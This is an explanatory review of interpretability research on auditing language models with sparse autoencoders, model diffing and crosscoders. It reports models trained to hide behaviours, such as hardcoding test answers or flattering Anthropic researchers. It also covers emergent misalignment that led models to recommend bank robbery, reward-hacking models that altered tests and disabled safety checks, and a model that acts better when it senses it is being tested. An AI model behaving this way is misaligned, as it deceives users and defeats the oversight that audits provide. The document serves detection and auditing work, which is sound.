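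In AuditBench, SAEs succeeded most clearly on a model that expresses scepticism about regulating AI when it discusses specific legislation. This model learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, so the agent asked about AI policy until it became clear that the model was biased against regulating AI in particular.

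A difference this large is unlikely to be luck. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 32 runs, the default agent would have got one or none less than 1% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case from 56 models because the tool helped so much, which makes that figure weaker evidence than it looks. They had also tuned the tools, including the 0.4 threshold, on 12 models that included this one, so it isn't a fully independent test.

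The tuning is less of a problem for comparisons between tools, because the other tools were developed on the same models. Several of them did better than the features. The agent identified the bias in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools. So the features were enough to lead the agent toward the bias in half of its runs, but they weren't necessary.

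In another case, the SAE tool returned relevant features but the agent still failed. When the model it was auditing gets a programming problem that can't be solved, it hardcodes the answers the tests expect and presents the code as a complete solution. The tool's features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent inferred that programming mattered, but it asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for hardcoded tests.

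The features identified the topic in both cases, but the topic was most of the answer only for AI regulation, probably because that topic is closer to the behaviour. Asking the model about an AI bill is already close to testing whether it opposes AI regulation. Asking it about programming won't reveal hardcoding unless the problem is impossible and comes with tests, and someone reads the code closely.

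For some behaviours, the right features may also never become active. No tool that uses the model's internals helped the agent find the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, probably because the 50 fixed prompts don't come from anyone at Anthropic, so nothing in them would trigger different treatment of the user. With a black-box tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with the weaker training.

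### Why good evidence doesn't always help

The hardcoding case is an example of what Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. To measure this gap, they also tested each tool without the agent, in two ways. In one test, a language model reads all of the tool's output at once and makes ten guesses. In the other, a language model that already knows the hidden behaviour judges whether each piece of output points towards it.

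The judge has a much easier job because it is given the answer. A feature for programming contests looks like an obvious clue to someone who has been told that the model cheats on programming tests, but an agent without that information has to pick it out of a long list of mostly irrelevant features. Any account of an SAE discovery that shows only the features that turned out to matter can likewise make the discovery look easier than it was.

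One cause of the gap is that agents fail to form the right hypothesis. Another is that they don't use the tools they have. Agents never called one of the black-box tools, which continues raw text, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools can also take the place of useful work. When agents read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, they questioned the target only about a third as often as the default agent. On document-trained models with the weaker training, this left them 5 points below the default agent.

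So the gap isn't specific to SAEs. One model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries from Petri described exactly this behavior, but agents mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and gave the wrong answer.

A more capable investigator might do better with the same features. Haiku is a small model, and three of the four human teams in the 2025 game succeeded, although they had a different target and a choice of techniques. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked agents to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with interpretability tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This is only indirect evidence about audits, because the task was to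 explain behaviour that was already visible.

AuditBench also reports a behaviour that the researchers had not planned. They had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and look for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. It found that some target models, after finishing an answer, went on to write the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all of them from models with the stronger training. The cause was a bug in the training data, and the researchers fixed it, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. Because nobody had planned this behaviour, it was an unknown concept in a stricter sense than any of the 14 planted ones, and it was found without a dictionary.

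### Finding a secret when its type is known

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave their auditor an easier search. They fine-tuned three kinds of model, each of which acts on a secret but won't state it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold". Another follows an instruction encoded in base64 in the prompt. The third answers as if the user is a woman, or in another version a man. The auditor is a small language model that is told which kind of secret to look for. It gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

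Because the auditor can't read thousands of features, Cywiński and colleagues rank them with a formula borrowed from text search:

$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average strength on selected tokens of the prompt, and $d_f$ is the share of tokens in general text on which it is active. The logarithm favours features that are rarely active. For example, a feature with average strength 4 that is active on 10% of all tokens scores $4 \ln 10 \approx 9.2$. A feature with average strength 3 that is active on only 0.1% of tokens scores $3 \ln 1000 \approx 20.7$ and ranks higher. For the gender models, the selected tokens are words like "I" and "my" in the user's message, where the model might represent who is speaking.

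The auditor then sees either descriptions of the top features or, for each feature, the tokens whose vectors are most similar to its direction. Two simpler methods also read the activations, without a dictionary or labels. The logit lens applies the model's final prediction step to a middle layer's activations to show which tokens the model would predict from them. The other method compares the activations directly with the model's token vectors.

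The table shows results for questions that ask for the secret directly, which the models usually refuse to answer. Figures are percent correct, except in the instruction column, which gives a similarity score out of 100.

| What the auditor sees besides the question and answer | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
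| Tokens similar to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Tokens similar to SAE features | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Best prompting method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

On gender, the SAE descriptions scored 21 points higher than the logit lens and 29 points higher than directly comparing activations with tokens. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took descriptions from the model before fine-tuning, using ordinary questions about topics like posture and exercise. The auditor was 50.0% accurate with these descriptions and 85.4% accurate with those from the fine-tuned model. The information therefore came from what the model learned in fine-tuning, not from the wording of the questions.

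The dictionary did worse on the other secrets. For the hidden instruction, comparing activations directly with tokens scored twice as high as using the SAE descriptions. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that tokens are more direct evidence for a specific secret, while descriptions are broader and vary in quality. That would also explain the result on gender, a broad concept that many features can reflect.

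Every method failed to find the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the word, which leaves little in its activations to find. When the auditor asked for hints instead, the model had to use the word, and accuracy was 42.1% with no tool, 62.4% with SAE descriptions, and 84.7% with tokens similar to SAE features. Tokens similar to the raw activation gave 85.1%, so the dictionary offered no improvement over using the activation directly.

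Methods that read activations may also look better on specially built models than they would in practice. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations. The activations were generally biased towards the secret, which made these methods unrealistically effective on the secret word. The published results come from models trained with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar concern about AuditBench, because narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually over long training.

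The comparison also has no probe. The auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender, so the researchers could have trained one on messages that reveal the writer's gender. Without that test, the 87.0% doesn't show whether the dictionary found something that a supervised method would have missed.

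## Finding what fine-tuning changed in a model

The SAE tool in AuditBench looked at one model at a time, whereas model diffing compares a model before and after training to isolate what changed. Its best-known use was to explain emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

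The effect isn't specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong answers to questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on those answers. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned.

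The behaviour was known and easy to measure, but its cause inside the model was unknown. There is no obvious reason why a model that learns to give bad car advice would also recommend bank robbery. Wang and colleagues looked for the connection among the features that fine-tuning had strengthened.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

They trained a TopK autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training data. It has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on each token. They used the same autoencoder for the original model and every fine-tuned copy, so each feature corresponds to the same direction in all of them.

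They then ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature $i$, they averaged its strength over all the tokens except the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and calculated the increase:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{before}}$$

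They averaged the increases over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest, about one in 2,000.

A large increase doesn't show that a feature causes the malice, because fine-tuning changes many other things about a model's answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ranking on four open models. Most of the 200 top-ranked features had no apparent connection to misalignment and concerned things like conversation structure or single tokens. Rank also didn't predict how much a feature affected behaviour.

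Wang and colleagues therefore tested all 1,000 by steering the original GPT-4o with each of them at the same strength. A language model graded the answers, and they kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment. Because strong steering can also make a model incoherent, they tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. The ten features that caused the most misalignment at those strengths made the final list. As a check, they also subtracted the ten directions from the activations of misaligned models, which made those models less misaligned. They waited until after these tests to read the texts on which the ten features fire most strongly.

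The dictionary used no labels, but selecting the features relied on prompts known to elicit the behaviour and on a grader that could recognise it. The researchers acknowledge that this is an unfair advantage over a real audit. To see how much the first step depended on this advantage, they ranked the features again by their increase on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, without the 44 prompts. The feature that mattered most came 58th, and three others from the final list of ten came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten weren't in the top 1,000. Someone who had never seen the malicious answers could therefore have come across these four features by reading about 75 descriptions. They would still have had to recognise which ones mattered, and the study didn't test whether anyone could.

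### The toxic persona

The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment ranked tenth by increase. In ordinary text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model drop its rules), especially those that ask the model to play a character who has no rules. It scores 0.96 at distinguishing these role-play prompts from ordinary requests and 0.93 at distinguishing them from other jailbreaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tokens closest to its direction include "killing" and "executions".

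When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards a feature they call "toxic persona", its answers resembled a comic-book villain's. For example, when a prompt offered it one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction. Steering with the toxic persona feature makes the model recommend more crimes but doesn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire feature also produces factual errors. Satire features were more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in models trained on subtly wrong advice, and the first group gave more absurd answers.

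These features suggest an explanation for emergent misalignment. A model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also picks up their other behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested part of this by steering the model towards the toxic persona without fine-tuning it. The model became better at predicting the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse on almost all the good-advice ones. Strengthening this feature alone can therefore lower the loss during fine-tuning on bad advice.

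They also found evidence for the explanation without using a dictionary. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for wrong answers. Its reasoning then sometimes mentioned characters such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". A researcher could have got the idea of a persona from those transcripts.

### Repeating the result on open models

The most useful steering figures come from Vetter and colleagues' August 2026 study. They compared each misaligned model with a control they had fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. They then read the descriptions of the features with the largest differences, chose about 30 per model, and steered with each.

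About 20% of these features made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest was a feature for harmful jailbreak characters in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. It produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning on bad advice produced them at most 35% of the time in any of the four models. Subtracting one feature from misaligned copies of Gemma 2 9B reduced their rate of misaligned answers to nearly 1%.

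Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with random features from the same top 200. These produced misaligned answers between 0.06% and 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by description. So reading the descriptions helped, but most of the chosen features still did little, and the 62% was exceptional. Vetter and colleagues also knew what to look for, because they followed the 2025 study in giving priority to jailbreaks, toxicity and sarcasm, while Wang and colleagues had to discover the relevant concept themselves.

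To find out where the persona features come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Stories about villains may explain what the features respond to, but something about the form or wording of the training examples also matters. The web documents are only a stand-in for the models' original training data, which the developers haven't disclosed.

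### Warnings before the behavioural test

Among the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on synthetic data, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This isn't an independent test, because they had picked the feature for rising in nine misaligned models, and the test set included those nine.

Two other results are better evidence that the feature can give a warning. In the first, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A developer watching the feature would have had reason to inspect the data well before the behavioural test showed anything.

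The second case involved reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming solutions that cheat, for example by changing the code's tests. This model also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions. Further tests showed that the cheating model was more likely to deceive users and disable safety checks. The feature had pointed to a problem that the misalignment test missed, though these other behavioural tests found it too.

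The feature also failed to activate on some misaligned answers from some of the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written text. Many of these answers were borderline incoherent, and the researchers suspect they had a different cause.

Using the feature as a warning means detecting a known concept, which probes usually do well. The study had activations from aligned and misaligned models that could have been used to train a probe, but it reports no comparison with one. The results show that the feature carries an early signal but leave open whether a dictionary is the best way to get it.

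### What a supervised direction could have done

A supervised method did achieve the two-way control. Wang and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to a well-behaved model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them better behaved. The method needed labels, which a grader could supply because the behaviour was already known.

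The difference between averages is unlabeled and combines everything that distinguishes the two groups of answers, so a researcher knows only that it goes with misalignment. It doesn't separate a villain from a satirist. Soligo and colleagues found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to specify the kinds first.

Persona vectors have the opposite limitation because a researcher must first name the trait and describe it in words. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this method, which comes from Chen and colleagues. An automatic procedure collects activations for two contrasting groups, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages. Researchers can use the vector to watch for the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

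Anyone who had read the models' plans for bank robbery might have guessed "evil" and built a persona vector for it, but "sarcastic" is a much less obvious guess. The dictionary features pointed to both kinds of character before anyone had proposed them. Wang and colleagues tried both SAEs and simpler methods, and say that SAEs let them progress faster. Their report is useful evidence, but they don't give a side-by-side comparison.

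### Reading the difference without a dictionary

A direction doesn't need a dictionary to get a name, however. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the change in the middle layer's activations:

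$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\mathrm{after}}(x_n) - h_j^{\mathrm{before}}(x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is one of the $N$ texts. The calculation needs no labels beyond knowing which model is which.

They used two methods to turn the difference into words. With Patchscope, they inserted it into a prompt that repeats words and recorded the words the model produced. They also steered the fine-tuned model with an amplified version of the difference and read its answers. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for this model. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model mentioned cat coffee. The training data never mentioned cats, so reading it would not have revealed the preference.

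Minder and colleagues gave such results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained to do. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. A 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the topic or general aim, and a 4 or 5 required specific details. For comparison, they also tested a version of the agent that could only chat with the models.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Models scoring 2 or more | Models scoring 4 or more |
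|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is strong competition for dictionaries, although Minder and colleagues didn't test a dictionary on the same models. The agent did worse on models with emergent misalignment than it did overall. Without sending any prompts, it reliably recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six.

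The method may work partly because of how the test models were fine-tuned. When every fine-tuning example has the same theme, a model can lower its loss by representing that theme even on unrelated text. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activation along $\bar{\delta}$ with its value from the original model. All three models tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if constantly representing the theme was a form of overfitting.

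Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. These results support Sheshadri and colleagues' concern about narrow fine-tuning, which also applies to dictionaries. The 5% result for the toxic persona only partly addresses this concern, because the good and bad examples in each mixture still came from the same field.

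### Dictionaries trained on both models

Wang and colleagues used a dictionary trained on one model. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, so it can have features that belong mainly to one of them. This should help identify what narrow fine-tuning changed, but an ordinary crosscoder tries to reconstruct all of both models' activations, and a small change makes up so little of them that the crosscoder may not learn a feature for it.

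*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a second training goal of reconstructing the difference between the two models using only features outside a shared set. It also trained on each model's answers to general prompts, because text that reflects the fine-tuning makes the difference easier to learn.

Kassem and colleagues tested their crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models, six of them emergently misaligned, and examined the three features most specific to each fine-tuned version. In all ten cases, at least one of these features fired on relevant text and changed the model's behaviour when they steered with it. An earlier crosscoder with a reserved set of shared features succeeded on six models. Another standard version succeeded on either four or five, as the paper gives both figures. They already knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a feature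 matched it, which makes the test easier than an audit.

The paper calls the older crosscoders' failures "false positives", but they are misses. Its test for false positives compared two identical copies of Llama. A feature's score is 0.5 if it belongs equally to both models and approaches 0 or 1 if it belongs to only one. Every non-shared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't show a difference where none existed.

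In the emergently misaligned models, Delta-Crosscoder found a second feature, which controls refusal. Adding its direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Nobody had set out to change refusal, so finding this feature is a better example of discovery than recovering the topic of the training data.

Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well as Minder and colleagues' method, which uses activation differences. In the Delta-Crosscoder test, a language model was given five texts on which the feature fired and two steered answers, and had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored similarly for emergent misalignment and implanted false facts, and both got full marks for a secret word. Activation differences scored higher for a love of cats. However, Kassem and colleagues took the best scores from the earlier paper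 instead of running both methods under the same conditions. Minder's agent could also question the models, while the grader in the new test couldn't. The results therefore show that a dictionary can do about as well as the simpler method, but not that it finds more.

### Predicting side effects

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper also led by Kassem, used crosscoders to study the broader question of what else changes when developers modify a model. The researchers trained a crosscoder on general text, without the fine-tuning data. They had a language model describe the features that had become stronger or weaker, then used the descriptions to predict side effects.

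MNEME's clearest result concerns unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make biological weapons. This can also damage legitimate knowledge of biology or chemistry. Across three models, MNEME predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy on which subjects in a general knowledge test scores would fall. Random guessing scored 47%. GPT-4o, which guessed from only the unlearning topic, also did far worse than MNEME.

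The results for harmful behaviour are weaker. For emergent misalignment, the paper reports an accuracy of 68.2% in its table but 50% in its introduction. The table also gives a recall (the share of relevant cases that the method flagged) of 68.2% and a precision (the share of flagged cases that were relevant) of 100%. These figures are consistent only if every test case was relevant. The test therefore could not measure false alarms, and a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

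In another test, the model had become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. MNEME scored 92.9%. GPT-4o's guess scored 94.1%, because the risk was already familiar enough to predict without examining the modified model's internals.

### Comparing only the models' answers

An even simpler approach, tested in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), uses no activations. Pairs of models answered the same 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". The paper compares this approach with an SAE method that runs the answers through a separate reader model and looks for features that fire more often on one model's answers. Because that SAE method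 also compares texts, its result doesn't directly test the procedure that found the toxic persona.

Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts and measured frequency and accuracy separately. Frequency is the share of prompts to which a hypothesis applies, and accuracy is how often it picks the right model when it applies. Earlier work had combined the two by subtracting wrong picks from right ones. With that method, a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 10 points, the same as one that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

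They compared three pairs of models:

- **Risky financial advice.** Fine-tuning on such advice had made a Qwen model emergently misaligned. Both methods noticed the harmful advice, but only the language model noticed that the answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.
- **A hidden assumption.** A Gemma model had learned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this.
- **Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.** Both methods found that the newer version used more tables. A direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.

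The methods had similar accuracy and frequency throughout. The language model's hypotheses were more general and more often passed a check against the data that had produced them, while the SAE's were closer to particular tokens. For example, the language model reported tables, while the SAE reported the characters used to draw them. These results give little reason to start with an SAE when trying to find out how a new model behaves differently.

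Examining a model's internals might be worth the effort in cases like the failure on gender. The assumption almost never appeared in the answers to these prompts, so comparing answers could not have revealed it. Cywiński and colleagues' auditor usually recovered the gender from SAE descriptions, but it had been told what kind of secret to look for.

### Diffing a model meant for release

Most of these studies use models that researchers altered on purpose. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the 2025 safety report for that model, is closer to real use. It applied diffing to the later stages of the model's training, which cover far more than one narrow theme. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, SAE features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often as this training went on.

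This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features by steering, the model said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models. The features explained only a small part of the variation from one answer to the next.

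Researchers already knew something about evaluation awareness, since the model sometimes said outright that it suspected a test. Diffing added evidence that the internal representation had grown during training, including in cases where the model said nothing about it. Anthropic used supervised and unsupervised methods together, so we can't tell from the system card how much the dictionary contributed. Anthropic also used the technique for another system card, which has a section on "unsupervised model diffing" followed by one on monitoring features that researchers chose in advance.

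## Comparing two models with different architectures

The toxic persona study could use one dictionary for every model because all of them were versions of GPT-4o. Models from different developers don't have directions in common, and their activations may differ in size. At the layers that one study compared, activations have 2,880 numbers per token in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 in a small DeepSeek model. Some diffing methods can't handle such pairs. For example, a method described in the Transformer Circuits Thread needs two checkpoints of the same model because it tracks how dictionary features change through successive fine-tuning runs.

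Crosscoders don't have this restriction. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used them to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They found political features, as they had expected, and also an unexpected feature for refusing copyright requests.

### One set of features for two models

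Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ into a single list of feature strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^A_{\mathrm{enc}} x^A + W^B_{\mathrm{enc}} x^B + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

It then rebuilds each model's activation from those strengths, using a separate set of directions for each model:

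$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i z_i d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i z_i d_i^B$$

The directions $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ can have different numbers of dimensions. They count as one feature because the same strength $z_i$ multiplies both.

The two activations must also come from the same piece of text, which is a problem when the models split text into different tokens. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model but "198" and "9" in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken's program adds tokens to the shorter span until the text matches, then takes each model's activation at the last token. In a sample of 1,000 texts, it aligned more than 99%.

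In the autoencoder described at the start, every direction had length one. In a crosscoder the lengths vary, and they show how much a feature contributes to each model. The relative decoder norm compares them:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

If a feature's direction has length 1.2 in model A and 0.3 in model B, then $R_i^A = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8$, so the feature belongs mostly to A. As in the Delta-Crosscoder test, features shared equally score 0.5, those exclusive to A score 1, and those exclusive to B score 0.

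### Why training favours shared features

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain why an ordinary crosscoder is poor at finding differences. Its loss adds up the errors and the penalties for both models:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \left(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\right)$$

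Suppose a feature lowers the squared error by 3 in each model that uses it and adds a penalty of 1 per model. A shared feature then improves the loss by $6 - 2 = 4$, and an exclusive one by $3 - 1 = 2$. When the dictionary has room for only one of them, training yields the shared feature. An exclusive feature can match that improvement by being active on twice as many tokens, which is easiest if it responds to several unrelated things.

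Real crosscoders show this pattern. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a Claude model with its fine-tuned version, the features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many fired on unrelated texts. Lindsey and colleagues had found between four and five thousand exclusive features for each model when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, and they couldn't immediately interpret most of these features.

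Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed the problem by setting aside some features as shared and giving them a lower penalty, so that they would account for most of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive features became less active and easier to interpret.

### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) instead reserves features for the differences. It divides the dictionary into three sets before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. Leaving out the fixed offsets, the loss is

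$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} z_i d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} z_i d_i^B \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

The last term revives features that have stopped activating. A version of TopK replaces the L1 penalty and keeps an average of 200 features active per token. Features in $I_A$ aren't used to reconstruct model B, so training can't lower the loss by turning them into shared features.

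Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They generated activations from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, with 51 concepts exclusive to each model. They passed model B's directions through a random transformation to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's features pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

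The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real language models. But it usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had placed in an exclusive set, and others matched no concept.

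Jiralerspong and Bricken think it is worth accepting more false positives in a safety audit to miss fewer features, because an auditor can test a suspicious feature and discard it but can't test one that was never listed. That is reasonable if the list is short enough to check, but in the real comparisons it was too long.

### Scoring exclusivity

The relative decoder norm can't show whether the DFC's exclusive features are really exclusive, because the design fixes it at 0 or 1 for every reserved feature. Even two identical copies of a model, like those in the Delta-Crosscoder study, would give such values. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder:

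1. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. They used the map to translate a feature's direction into the other model.
3. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, using open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5.

The exclusivity score is 6 minus the similarity, so a feature scores 5 if its effect doesn't transfer at all. The DFC's exclusive features scored 5 more often than those of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored only 1. In the ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average relative norm of 0.89, so their directions were still about an eighth as long in Qwen as in Llama.

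A high exclusivity score can also mean that the translation failed. In one of the paper's examples, Llama described itself as a floating island resort when steered with a feature for floating islands. Qwen, steered with the translated feature, repeated phrases such as "the user is the user". Claude rated the similarity 1, so the feature scored 5 for exclusivity, but Qwen presumably represents floating islands too. Other features with perfect scores concern hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and dowries. The translation problem affects both crosscoders, so comparing them is more informative than any single score.

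Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to mean only that one model has a direction with no simple linear counterpart in the other, not that the other model lacks the concept.

### From thousands of features to eight

Each model had about 6,550 reserved features. Jiralerspong and Bricken counted a feature as interpretable if Claude could use its description to tell matching texts from random ones at least 80% of the time. Thousands passed, too many to read, so they also asked Claude to flag features related to harms such as discrimination, censorship, deception and violence. They then examined flagged features and used them to steer the models.

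| Model | Active | Interpretable | Flagged | Presented as main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

The eight main findings are less than 1% of the 1,063 flagged features. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour. The flagged features mostly concern general safety topics, and many have a near-duplicate in the other model. Llama and Qwen each have "exclusive" features for hacking, sexual content, violence and jailbreaks, although they refuse such requests in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The design may also contribute, since it reserves the same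 number of features for each model however few real differences there are.

The flagging step also limits what the method can discover. Training the crosscoder requires no list of concepts, but Claude's instructions contained a list of harms, so a strange but apparently harmless difference could easily have been among the thousands of features that nobody examined.

### Political features in Llama and Qwen

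The main Qwen feature concerns alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the feature, Qwen produced text resembling government propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. Three narrower features concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. Strengthening any of these made Qwen bring up the official Chinese position in reply to "What's on your mind?"

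The feature's automatic description mentions "Chinese human rights issues, political dissent, and persecution of activists" but not censorship or support for the government. The description gives the topic, but the feature's effect on Qwen's answers became clear only through steering.
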